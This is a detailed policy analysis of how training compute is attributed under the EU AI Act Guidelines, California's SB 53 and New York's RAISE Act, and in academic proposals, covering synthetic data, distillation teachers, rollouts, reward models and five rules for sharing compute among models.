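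For the 10^25 test, the general rule is to include all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. The Commission gives examples of what developers must include and what they may leave out, and says the list of exclusions may change as technology develops.

Developers can calculate either kind of compute from chip-time or from the model's architecture. Every operation counts equally, so training in an 8-bit format does not reduce the total. The draft applied the 6 FLOP rule to active parameters. The final version applies it to all parameters, but only for dense models. Developers of mixture-of-experts models can still count the operations their architecture actually performs.

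### What the Commission includes and leaves out

If a developer trains on synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, it must count the compute for the forward passes that generated the data, including any text it rejected. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, and the compute for all 100 counts. If the samples were equally long, a developer that counted only the ten it kept would report a tenth of the compute used to generate them all.

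Developers need not count compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data. The Commission excludes it because such data may be indistinguishable from other public data. This makes sense for AI-generated pages that a developer collects from the web without knowing who wrote them. It makes less sense for a dataset labelled as synthetic, and the exclusion has no exception for developers that publish their own synthetic data. Two companies could generate the same text with the same compute, and only the one that kept the text private would have to count that compute.

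Under this distinction, the compute for the DeepSeek-R1 solutions in the training data of Meta's CWM need not count, because those solutions came from public datasets. The compute for the Llama and Qwen models that operated Meta's software environments would count if Meta kept the resulting data private.

The Commission also distinguishes rejected samples from failed experiments. A developer may leave out the compute for failed experiments in generating synthetic data if it discards the results, because such experiments improve the model only through what people learn from them. For example, Pleias and its partners spent at least 4,659 GPU-hours generating text that did not reach their final corpus. Those hours would count under the 10^25 definition if they generated the text as candidates for the corpus and then filtered it out, but not if it came from experiments with methods they later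 abandoned. A developer has some freedom in how it describes such work.

When a developer merges the weights of several models or starts from existing weights, the Commission counts the compute used to train those weights. It does not count the compute used to train a distillation parent (its term for a teacher) or auxiliary models such as reward models, and it gives no reason for these exclusions. One practical advantage of excluding teachers is that a developer does not need another company's training records, but the exclusion also applies when the developer trained the teacher itself.

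Under the rule for parents, DeepSeek may leave out the compute it used to train the specialist models that it distilled into DeepSeek-V4. That compute would count if DeepSeek had averaged the specialists' weights instead, even though training them would have taken the same amount.

The exclusion for parent models seems to cover the specialists even if they started from V4's own pre-trained weights. In that case they could be versions of V4, because the Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after its large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and compute that updates a model's weights must count. However, the exclusion applies even when the parent and the student are the same model. It still can't sensibly remove the pre-training compute that the student inherited through its weights.

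The Commission also excludes compute used for evaluations and safety tests that do not improve the model, and for recomputing activations to save memory. Recomputing every activation requires roughly another forward pass, which would raise the usual 6 FLOP per parameter per token to 8. A developer that estimates compute from chip-time therefore has to subtract the recomputation if its utilisation figure includes it.

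### Rollouts, teacher probabilities and scoring

The Commission does not specifically address the compute commonly used to generate rollouts, run a teacher to obtain probabilities, or run a reward model. The general rule favors counting all three because they contribute to the model's capabilities, but the argument is stronger for some than for others.

The argument is strongest for rollouts, which are text that a model generates and a developer uses for training. Developers rarely publish them, so they fit the rule for private synthetic data. Discarded answers would count too, including groups in which every answer gets the same score.

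The compute used to generate a teacher's probabilities probably counts as well. The Commission excludes the compute used to train a parent model, but not the compute used to run it afterwards. Stored probabilities are also data that forward passes generated, so the rule for private synthetic data could apply even if the developer computed them long before training the student.

Codistillation, which Meta used for Llama 4 Maverick, complicates this reading. Forward passes that both trained the teacher, Behemoth, and supplied probabilities to Maverick are part of Behemoth's training, so Meta could reasonably leave them out of Maverick's total. If Meta had run a finished Behemoth over the same text, the passes would probably count, even if Maverick received the same kind of information.

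The exclusion for reward models also covers only their training. The general rule suggests that a developer should count the compute used to score rollouts, because the scores determine how the weights change and scoring is therefore not a purely diagnostic test. The same reasoning applies to judge models that select synthetic data, although the Commission's rule on such data mentions only the passes that generate it.

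A developer that leaves the judge out of its count can omit most of the compute used to create a dataset. With the 32-vote judge that Banerjee and colleagues used, a developer that counted only the compute used to write the data would omit roughly 99% of the total.

The compute reported for reinforcement learning with a reference model, a reward model and a critic depends on which operations are counted. If all three models are as large as the student, the work takes 20 FLOP per parameter per rollout token. The best reading of the Guidelines leaves out the critic's training, which reduces the count to 14. A developer that also left out running the other models would report 8, and one that counted only updates to the student would report 6.

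These items are less likely to count toward the 10^23 test, which includes only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. A developer could argue that a rollout contributes directly only when a training pass processes it. A regulator could reply that the update could not happen without the rollout, its score or the teacher's probabilities. Neither the wording nor the Commission's examples settle the question.

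DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training fell about 3 × 10^23 short of the 10^25 FLOP threshold, close enough for the choice of what else to count to matter. Suppose the only other counted work was on-policy distillation, in which one teacher with the same number of active parameters graded each answer. The total would reach the threshold after about 600 billion tokens if DeepSeek counted generating the answers, grading them and updating the model, or after about a trillion if it counted only the updates. Even 600 billion is almost three times the maximum number of tokens R1-Zero could have generated.

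### The 30% margin

A developer may use any estimation method if it believes the overall result is accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports. The draft was much stricter about approximations, presuming them valid only if they changed the result by less than 5%. Developers must document their assumptions, method and the uncertainty. When they notify the Commission that a model meets the threshold, they must give the compute to two significant figures.

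The margin around DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training estimate of 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP covers actual values from 6.8 × 10^24 to 1.26 × 10^25. The Commission compares the estimate itself with the threshold, so an estimate just below 10^25 does not trigger notification, even though the actual total may be higher. The estimate must reflect the developer's best judgement, so the developer cannot choose the lower end of the range for convenience. It must also continue to monitor its compute.

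The 30% margin makes it easier to estimate the compute used to generate text bought from a closed model. Epoch AI estimates that generating phi-4's synthetic data took about 25% as much compute as pre-training. If the total included only pre-training and generation, generation could have taken up to two and a half times that estimate without moving the total outside the margin. The margin helps less when generating the synthetic data takes more compute than training the student, because an error in the generator's size then changes the total almost proportionally.

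The 30% margin applies to estimating the compute that counts, not to deciding which compute counts. A developer cannot leave out known generation compute merely because it is less than 30% of the total. Adding the compute used to train an excluded teacher would not make the estimate more accurate under the Commission's definition.

### Whether a distilled model inherits its parent's status

The law firm DLA Piper reads the Guidelines as requiring developers to count the original model's compute towards a distilled or quantised version. It concludes that a smaller variant of a general-purpose model will also be a general-purpose model. This is right for quantised models, which store the original weights in a less precise format. For distilled models, the claim about compute conflicts with the exclusion for training parents.

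Its conclusion about legal status has more support. The Commission says that distillation, quantisation and merging make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, so it defines "model" broadly. It treats later development by the original company as part of the same model's lifecycle. If a company distils its own large model into a smaller one, the smaller model could be part of that lifecycle and share the large model's legal status, even though a separate count of its compute would leave out the large model's training.

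This argument doesn't cover every student, so the body of the Guidelines does not support a general rule that students inherit their teachers' status. A lifecycle begins with a large pre-training run, so a student with its own large run, such as the Gemma models that Google pre-trained with distillation, looks like a separate model. A company that trains on a competitor's outputs does not modify the competitor's model.

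DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 illustrates the rule for modifying another company's model, although DeepSeek released it before these obligations applied. DeepSeek fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen weights, so the original model under the rule is Qwen, not R1. The fine-tuning took about 1.7 to 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP. If a modifier does not know and cannot estimate the original model's compute, the lowest threshold that can apply is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22. The fine-tuning used less than a tenth of that.

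DLA Piper points out that fine-tuning can materially change a model's abilities with far less than a third of the original compute. The legal test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the one-third figure is only an indication. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states the rule more firmly, saying that modifiers take on a developer's duties when they use more than a third of the original compute.

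The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk if it has equivalent capabilities or impact, even if its counted compute is below 10^25 FLOP. A strong student model can therefore fall under the stricter rules even though its teacher's training compute does not count. A developer whose model is above the threshold can try to show, using benchmark results and other evidence, that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, but it cannot avoid the category by arguing that its safeguards reduce the risk.

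### Microsoft's objection to counting synthetic data

Before the Commission adopted the Guidelines, Microsoft asked it to remove the requirement to track compute for synthetic data. The request appears in *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*. Microsoft's German subsidiary sent the paper to Germany's economics ministry on 23 June 2025, about a month after the public consultation closed. *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025), an entry in the German parliament's lobbying register (Lobbyregister), identifies the subsidiary as the sender.

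Microsoft argued that the compute used to generate data is not directly connected to the data that reaches the final training mixture. It wrote that developers rarely use an entire synthetic dataset and cannot feasibly isolate the compute behind the parts they do use.

The Commission kept the requirement, but its rule on discarded data avoids part of this problem. A developer that generates text for one model does not need to trace each accepted passage back to the GPU that produced it. It can estimate the compute by multiplying the total number of tokens generated, including discarded ones, by twice the generator's active parameters. The exclusion for public data removes other hard-to-trace sources, and the 30% margin allows for incomplete records.

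Microsoft's objection is stronger when several models share a dataset. Suppose a company generates a trillion tokens and trains two models on different halves. Text that one model didn't use wasn't necessarily discarded, since the other model used it. The Commission doesn't explain whether to count half the generation compute towards each model or all of it. Generation compute is also difficult to trace when a company buys a filtered dataset and the seller doesn't disclose how much text it rejected. The draft addressed that case directly, but the final version only gives companies a general permission to estimate.

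Microsoft also objected to a draft rule for companies that modify other developers' models. Under the draft, such a company could have taken on the duties for systemic risk if the original compute plus its own exceeded 10^25 FLOP. Microsoft warned that a small company could exceed that threshold through a minor change, and might avoid making safety improvements as a result. The final version has no such rule. A company that added 5% to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training compute would bring the combined total to about 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, but its 5% addition would be far below the one-third threshold for modifiers.

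If the original developer stayed below 10^25 FLOP and the modifier stayed below one-third, neither would have to notify the Commission on the basis of compute, even if their combined compute exceeded 10^25 FLOP. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final Guidelines, notes that later training by the original developer never creates a new model under the final version. The draft would have treated a sufficiently large modification as a distinct model.

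Developers must therefore keep adding to the total after release. A model that had used 8 × 10^24 FLOP at launch would cross the threshold if its developer later used another 3 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning. A developer could dispute this requirement on the grounds that Recital 111 refers to work "prior to deployment". The Commission's approach is easier to defend if each updated version counts as a new deployment.

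### Revisions and enforcement through 2026

The counting rules of July 2025 appear to remain in place. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported in February that the Commission planned to review the compute threshold, citing an internal note seen by the news service MLex. Microsoft had asked for a threshold of 10^26 instead of 10^25. The review could change the figure without changing what counts toward it. The Commission can adjust the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and revise its Guidelines separately.

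Mayer Brown (2026) says guidelines on general-purpose models were published on 18 July 2026. This is probably a mistake for 18 July 2025, the date on the Commission's document, rather than evidence of a new version.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the EU AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) calls the later deadlines for high-risk AI systems the most significant change. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* says the Act's core requirements are unchanged.

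On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August.

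Mondaq describes two groups of requests. One concerned safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data, and also covered copyright. By Mondaq's description, neither group focused on how developers calculate compute, but training-data summaries could help the AI Office find synthetic datasets that a compute estimate should include.

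### American laws

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure, and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order counted both integer and floating-point operations, but did not specify whether the total included compute for synthetic data, teacher models or rollouts. President Trump rescinded it in January 2025.

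California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. The total includes computing for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. Because the law refers to computing used for reinforcement learning rather than for weight updates, the natural reading includes rollouts and probably scoring.

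SB 53 does not mention synthetic data or distillation. The items it requires to be counted are a minimum, so a regulator could argue that generating training text also counts as compute used to train the model. That argument would be weaker than in the EU, where recital 111 names synthetic data. A model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP of its own training and 7 × 10^25 FLOP of private text generation would exceed the EU threshold whether or not text generation counted, but would exceed California's only if it did.

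California also differs in how it treats companies that modify another developer's model. Its law applies to developers that have themselves used, or intend to use, enough compute to meet the threshold, so a company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model should not become a frontier developer merely because the original training run was large.

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions each year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must prefer simple definitions that outsiders can verify. This makes it harder to add indirect compute to the definitions, since outsiders can't recover a teacher's compute or the number of discarded samples from a model's weights.

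The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 took another approach to distillation. It defined a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. A model distilled from a frontier model also qualified if its own compute cost exceeded $5 million, so nobody would have had to decide how much of the teacher's compute to add to the student's.

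The cost limit would have excluded many small student models. At $2 per GPU-hour, $5 million buys 2.5 million GPU-hours, almost as many as DeepSeek reported for V3's official training. The clause would also have been hard to enforce against a developer that concealed its teacher, because current detection methods work much better when investigators already have the right candidate teacher.

New York amended the act before its effective date of 1 January 2027, bringing it closer to California's law. The distillation clause in the 2025 version is therefore not a reliable guide to the law that will apply.

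### Industry standards and the rules compared

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Microsoft helped found, published a brief on measuring training compute in 2024. A year later, Microsoft wrote in its paper that the field still had no standardised method, and asked the AI Office to support international work on one. Without a common method, two developers can report different totals for the same kind of training, even if both calculate correctly.

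The table compares the three texts that go furthest in defining what counts. "Probably" and "unclear" mark interpretations, not explicit rules.

| Item | EU draft, April 2025 | EU Guidelines, 10^25 test | EU Guidelines, 10^23 test | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Included | Included | Included | Included |
| Updates in reinforcement learning | Included | Included | Included | Included |
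| Rollouts | Probably included | Probably included | Unclear | Probably included |
| Running a reward model | Probably included | Probably included | Unclear | Probably included |
| Training a reward model | Unclear | Excluded | Probably excluded | Unclear |
| Generating private synthetic data | Included, with reasonable estimates | Included, with discarded samples | Probably excluded | Not mentioned |
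| Generating public synthetic data | Included, with no exception | Excluded | Probably excluded | Not mentioned |
| Running a teacher for its probabilities | Probably included | Probably included | Unclear | Not mentioned |
| Training a teacher | Not mentioned | Excluded | Probably excluded | Not mentioned |
| Training of inherited weights | Included | Included | Unclear if another company trained them | Included |
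| Exploratory research | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Stated tolerance | 5% for approximations | 30% overall | 30% overall | None |

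## Ways to attribute shared compute to one model

Under the European Guidelines, a developer that distils a model probably has to count the compute for running the teacher, but can leave out the compute for training it. Other rules include both, include neither, or divide the teacher's training compute among its students. The choice of rule can change the total for the same student by a factor of several hundred.

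### Five rules applied to one student

Most existing practice and most proposals follow one of five rules, where m is the model in question:

- The direct rule includes only the passes that update the model's own weights: total(m) = direct(m).
- The forward-pass rule adds all the forward passes that developers ran for this model, for example to write its rollouts or its synthetic text: total(m) = direct(m) + forward(m).
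- The upstream rule also adds the whole training of every earlier model that contributed: total(m) = direct(m) + forward(m) + upstream(m).
- The sharing rule adds a share of each contributing model's total instead of the whole.
- The equivalence rule replaces the count with an estimate of the compute that ordinary training, without help from other models, would need to produce an equally capable model.

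The table applies them to the invented 8-billion-parameter student with the 400-billion-parameter teacher.

| Rule | FLOP | Relative to 10^23 | Relative to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 9.6 × 10^22 | 4% below | 1% of it |
| Direct | 1.04 × 10^23 | 4% above | 1% of it |
| Forward-pass | 2.9 × 10^24 | 29 times | 29% of it |
| Sharing, with ten equal students | 6.5 × 10^24 | 65 times | 65% of it |
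| Upstream | 3.9 × 10^25 | 390 times | 3.9 times |
| Equivalence, if distillation helped | Between 1.04 × 10^23 and 3.9 × 10^25 | Above | Above or below |

The result of the EU's 10^23 test depends on whether the reinforcement learning updates are counted, although they add only 8% to the pre-training compute. The student reaches the 10^25 threshold only if the teacher's own training is counted, because the compute for running the teacher over trillions of tokens still leaves the student at less than a third of that threshold.

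With a mixture-of-experts teacher that has 49 billion active parameters instead, the forward-pass total would fall to 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP and the upstream total to 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP. The student would stay below 10^25 FLOP even if its total included all of the teacher's training compute.

### Sharing a teacher among its students

The sharing rule needs a formula that also works when the teacher had teachers:

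total(m) = own(m) + Σ share(p, m) × total(p)

Here own(m) is the model's direct compute plus the compute for forward passes made for it. The sum runs over its parents p, the earlier models that contributed to it, and share(p, m) is the fraction of p's total that the rule assigns to m. Suppose the teacher in the example had been assigned 20% of an older model's total of 10^25 FLOP. The teacher's total would be 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and if a student were assigned a tenth of that, its total would include 2% of the older model's.

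If the teacher has ten such students and no other use, the developer has used 6.5 × 10^25 FLOP in total, with 3.6 × 10^25 going to the teacher and 2.9 × 10^24 to each student. Equal sharing assigns each student 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so the ten figures add up to the actual total. Under the upstream rule they add up to 3.9 × 10^26, six times the actual total.

Many teachers are also products, so part of the total should stay with the teacher. If half stays, the teacher's figure is 1.8 × 10^25 and each student's falls to 4.7 × 10^24. The eleven figures again add up to 6.5 × 10^25. In general, summing the formula over all models gives:

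Σ total(m) = Σ own(m) + Σ passed(m)

The last term is the compute that the rule passes on from each model to its students. If the kept share and the passed shares of every model sum to one, subtracting the last term from both sides leaves the kept amounts on the left and the compute performed on the right. If a model's shares sum to more than one, some compute is counted twice, and if they sum to less, some is left out.

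Splitting shared compute between a teacher and its students avoids double counting, which is useful for industry statistics and carbon accounts. But the amount left to a model after the split should not be compared with a safety threshold. If all of a teacher's compute were reassigned to its students, its total would fall to zero, yet it would be as capable as before. A regulator would have to compare the threshold with each model's total before any compute is reassigned, and those totals count some of the same compute more than once.

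Double counting can also happen inside a single model. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, trains three specialists from it with another 10^24 FLOP each, and merges their weights. Each specialist has a total of 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding the three totals counts the base three times and gives 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, although the developer used only 8 × 10^24. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) recommends counting a shared base once and adding the compute unique to each specialist.

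For a mixture-of-experts model assembled from existing models, Erben and colleagues would count only the compute of the largest constituent. Ten models of 10^25 FLOP each would count as 10^25 FLOP, not 10^26. They argue that combining models mostly uses abilities the models already had, but acknowledge that taking the maximum could hide compute. The same argument would apply to merged models, so it is hard to see why compute should be summed for those.

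### Setting the shares

The formula does not determine the shares. Equal division is simple, but a student that learned from a thousand of the teacher's answers would be assigned as large a share as one that learned from a trillion tokens. Dividing in proportion to the tokens the teacher processed for each use avoids this problem. The teacher in the example processed 3.5 trillion tokens for the student. If it processed 350 trillion over its lifetime, including its work for customers, the student's share would be 1%, and the student's total would be 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

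However, nobody knows a model's lifetime token count until the developer retires it, and companies rarely publish the number even then. Carbon accounting has the same problem. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a proposed method for companies that buy AI services, notes that there is no standard way to spread training emissions over a model's use. In its example of a company spending $100,000 a year, training makes up 32% to 56% of the footprint, depending on the assumed lifetime token count.

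Shares also change as a teacher gains students. If the teacher's compute is divided equally among its students and the teacher has no other use, the first student in the example starts with a total of 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP. Once there are six students, each has 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP and falls below the EU threshold, although the first student itself has not changed. A law could fix the share at release, but the developer would then have to forecast how many students the teacher will have.

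The compute used to produce a teacher's stored outputs is easier to divide among models, because the developer knows which runs used them. *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (Lambert and Luccioni, 2026) measured the electricity used to fine-tune students with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, with and without a 32-billion-parameter teacher. The measurements included running the teacher but not training it. Fine-tuning the smallest student on ordinary data took 6.3 kWh. Training it on the teacher's stored probabilities took 5.2 kWh, or 17% less, but computing those probabilities took another 11 kWh. With data preparation and testing also included, distillation used 2.4 times as much energy as ordinary fine-tuning, for almost the same quality.

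The number of students that must reuse the stored outputs for distillation to break even is:

N = energy for the teacher's outputs ÷ energy saved in training each student

For the smallest student, this is 11 ÷ 1.1, or ten students. Lambert and Luccioni give five or six for the 7-billion-parameter student and four for the largest. When students train on text written by the teacher instead of on its probabilities, they give 11 and 6 for the two smaller students and 23 for the largest. The 23 looks like a misprint for "2–3", since their measurements give 10.6 ÷ 4.5, or 2.4.

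The comparison is fair only for the smallest student. The larger distilled students reached about 80% of the teacher's benchmark scores, while ordinary fine-tuning reached 90% or more, so a developer who broke even on energy with a larger student still had a worse model.

### Counting everything upstream

Casper and colleagues' proposal is the closest to the upstream rule. They want a developer to count all the compute it uses in developing the finished system, because every exclusion gives it a reason to shift work into the excluded category. Their count includes a teacher's training, data preparation, recomputation and abandoned branches of development. They concede that nobody can assign all of a company's basic research to particular models.

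The first of their two exemptions is for existing resources that anyone can get for free, because records of how these were made are often poor and every developer can start from them anyway. To stop a developer from exempting its own work by publishing it, regulators could still count anything the developer released shortly before the project began, for instance within six months.

Under this exemption, the student's total depends on who trained the teacher. If the developer trained the teacher privately, the total is 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer downloaded another company's open-weight model, the teacher's training is not counted and the total is 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a thirteenth as much. The two students could have identical weights. The difference is reasonable if the purpose is to find developers with unusual resources, but a regulator can't use it to judge what the student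 can do.

The other exemption is for work that only reduces risks to society, such as removing child abuse material from training data or teaching a model to refuse criminal requests. Developers would have to justify each case in a form that auditors can check. Erben and colleagues advise against this exemption because safety training can also improve capabilities, and the two are hard to separate. Exempting this work would probably change the totals little, since by their estimate, supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3 405B for any purpose took about 1% as much compute as pre-training.

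Casper and colleagues support counting teachers' compute by citing the consultation draft of the Commission's Guidelines, but the final version contradicts them on this point.

### Counting what depends on the model's current state

Erben and colleagues wrote their study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, although it does not represent the Commission's position. They describe their approach as inclusion by default, but their test is fairly narrow. A computation counts if it directly updates the model's weights or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state.

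They illustrate the second condition with AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. For each move, the program searched through possible continuations, which took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP. Training the network on that move took about 10^11 FLOP, so counting only the updates would miss more than 99% of the compute. They argue that the search counts because the positions it produced were valuable for the network at that stage of training and would have been much less useful for training another network. The same argument applies to rollouts in reinforcement learning.

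Their second case is Tülu 405B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, which learned from pairs of better and worse answers. Several outside models and an earlier version of Tülu wrote the answers, and another capable model graded them. The training program then compared the probabilities that the earlier version and the current one gave to each answer. Erben and colleagues leave out the compute for writing and grading the answers, since other developers could reuse the results. They count the compute for updating the model and for calculating the probabilities, which are useful only for this model. These two steps took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of the model's total, but the training raised its average score from 58.2 to 61.2.

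Reusable synthetic text therefore does not count under their rule, which is a clear difference from the Guidelines. They give several reasons:

- A developer may generate ten answers and keep one, or generate a hundred and keep one, so the size of a dataset does not determine the compute behind it.
- Auditors can't reliably tell whether a dataset contains synthetic text, or which model wrote it.
- Some datasets draw on many models. UltraFeedback, a public collection of graded answers, used 17, and the compute behind many of them is secret.
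- Companies that write their own synthetic text should not be worse off than companies that buy it.

Only the first two are measurement problems, and they affect outsiders more than the developer, which can log every token it generates. Erben and colleagues also acknowledge that recital 111 lists synthetic data generation as something to count.

Distillation fits their test badly. They list a teacher's probabilities as an example of compute to include, and would count running the teacher but not training it. But the teacher's probabilities for a fixed text do not depend on the student. A developer can compute them years in advance and use them for any student with the same vocabulary, so the test as worded should exclude the compute used to produce them. The invented student's total is 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP with that compute and 1.06 × 10^23 without it. On-policy distillation avoids this problem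 because the teacher grades answers that the current student has just written.

When models train together, the test includes more compute than the Guidelines do. Erben and colleagues count both halves of a generative adversarial network, in which one model produces images and another learns to detect them, because each model's training depends on the other. By the same reasoning, they would probably count the training of a critic that learns alongside the student in reinforcement learning, which the Guidelines appear to exclude.

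Two rules accompany the test. Developers would calculate compute both from chip-time and from parameters and tokens, then average the two estimates. In 23 published cases, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. (The main text specifies the geometric mean and the annex the harmonic mean, but at that gap the results differ by little more than 1%.) Developers could also skip detailed records for operations that together take less than 20% of total compute. For the invented student, everything done to the student itself makes up only 8% of the total when the compute for the teacher's probabilities is included, so the rule, read literally, would excuse the developer from keeping detailed records of the student's own training.

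### Estimating what ordinary training would need

The equivalence rule comes closest to what regulators want to know, since they use compute as a stand-in for capability. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) calls the figure this rule produces "adjusted compute", a term it takes from the researcher Matthew Barnett. The paper recommends that regulators allow for a reduction in compute of up to about tenfold when a developer reuses an earlier model.

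A single factor is easy to apply but cannot be right for every student, because the benefit of distillation varies with the student and the teacher. The law of Busbridge and colleagues gives only a lower and an upper limit for the equivalent compute, and for the invented student the upper limit is 375 times the lower.

A benchmark score can narrow the range only after training, but a developer may have to notify the Commission before training starts. The estimate also depends on the choice of test, since a student distilled on mathematics may do as well on mathematics tests, but not on other tests, as a model trained with much more compute.

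### Teachers that belong to someone else

Developers can already record the forward passes they run on their own hardware. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, calculates training compute using the hardware method in the Commission's Guidelines. During each reinforcement learning stage, 32 Nvidia B200 GPUs ran judge models that scored the answers, and the developers list those GPUs as a separate item. The Guidelines are unclear about scoring, so its inclusion here suggests that the forward-pass rule is workable, at least for models a developer runs itself.

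A developer that buys text from a closed model would have to estimate the compute from the price, as Casper and colleagues suggest. At the rental rate assumed in the worked example, generating the teacher's text cost $18 million, or $9 per million tokens. If the seller charged twice that and the buyer treated the whole price as GPU time, the buyer would estimate 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 1.6 × 10^24. Part of the extra money would pay for training the teacher, so a price-based estimate partly applies the sharing rule, even if nobody chose to use it.

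The upstream rule would also require the seller's training records, and the sharing rule would require a list of the teacher's other uses. A seller has little reason to give a customer either one, and even less reason to give them to a rival that used its model without permission.

Investigators may at least be able to identify the teacher. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares recurring sentence patterns in a model's answers with those of candidate teachers. The method needs only text, and it still found the teacher after the student had further training with reinforcement learning. A regulator could then work out which company to ask for records.

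### Matching the rule to the purpose

| Rule | What the developer needs | Double counting across models | If another company owns the teacher | Suitable purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Its own training logs | None | No extra information needed | Comparing students trained on the same existing data |
| Forward-pass | Logs of generation and scoring too | Only when models share outputs | Teacher's size, or an estimate from price | Screening before release; the cost of one more student |
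| Upstream | Records of every contributing model | For every shared teacher | Owner's training records | The cost of starting from nothing |
| Sharing | The same records, and all other uses of each teacher | None if shares sum to one | Owner's records and list of uses | Industry totals and emissions |
| Equivalence | Test results for the finished model | Not a count of work | No extra information needed | Comparing capabilities |

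For risk screening, a regulator can tolerate some error in the ranking of models. Erben and colleagues suggest using the threshold to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models, not to measure capability precisely. The upstream rule ranks small students too high. It places the hypothetical 8-billion-parameter student above its 400-billion-parameter teacher, and above any model trained without help on up to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The forward-pass rule ranks the student well below the teacher, which is probably correct, and the teacher still exceeds the threshold because of its own training. That helps only if the regulator knows the teacher exists and has authority over its developer.

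Claims about cost require a different choice, which depends on the question. DeepSeek's $294,000 for R1 is a fair estimate of the cost R1 added to a model the company already had. The $5.9 million figure, which includes V3, is closer to what a competitor with no base model would have needed to spend.

In efficiency research, the direct rule can favour methods that move work to the teacher. *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026) compares ways of distilling a model, including Prep-OPD, which first trains the teacher on situations the student gets into. It reports 16.4 GPU-hours of student training for Prep-OPD, 18.8 for Relay-OPD and 36.9 for FastOPD, and states that these figures exclude preparing the teacher. If the preparation took more than 2.4 GPU-hours and served only one student, and Relay-OPD needed no similar preparation, then Relay-OPD would use less compute in total than Prep-OPD.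 Lambert and Luccioni recommend publishing the energy used for the student and for the whole process, along with the number of students assumed to share the teacher's outputs. Readers could then apply whichever rule suits their question.

### Regulating capabilities or developers instead

The writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind doubt that any total is an adequate measure of capability. A sum treats all FLOP alike, although a FLOP of reasoning training may improve a model far more than a FLOP of pre-training. A regulator could give each kind of compute a weight:

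weighted total = w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ + w₃C₃ + …

Researchers don't know how much weight to give each kind of training compute, and the weights are probably not constant. For example, reasoning training may improve a model more when the reward model is better. A model with access to a search engine or a coding environment can also do more than the same model without them, with no additional training compute.

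Capability tests avoid these problems but have others. Erben and colleagues point out that scores vary with the wording of a question, that most benchmarks cover narrow subjects, and that a developer can make a model underperform on purpose. They also consider a threshold based on the cost of training. A limit of about $7 million would have matched the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but chips perform about 1.35 times as many operations per dollar each year, so a fixed cost limit would allow more compute over time. Regulators would also have to decide whether to count salaries and experiments. Casper and colleagues prefer separate limits for cost and compute, since text written by people is expensive but takes no compute, while synthetic text is cheap but takes compute to generate.

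Another option is to regulate companies. Casper and colleagues suggest that policymakers might regulate developers or families of related models, and the Epoch AI and DeepMind writers also mention regulating organisations or particular applications. In the example, the developer's total is 6.5 × 10^25 FLOP however it divides the teacher's compute among the ten students. Microsoft would also no longer have to decide how to assign one synthetic dataset to several models. A company total would still leave out a teacher that belongs to someone else, and it could lead to regulating a company that trains many small, harmless models.

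Regulators can also use compute as a first filter, then run capability tests on the models above the threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern AI models in use, supports keeping compute thresholds for this purpose, but notes that no existing threshold counts the compute spent running a model after release. An attribution rule that overstates a student's compute leads to an unnecessary evaluation. Understating it is more serious because the model may go untested, unless the regulator has another way to select it, such as the Commission's power to designate models below 10^25 FLOP.
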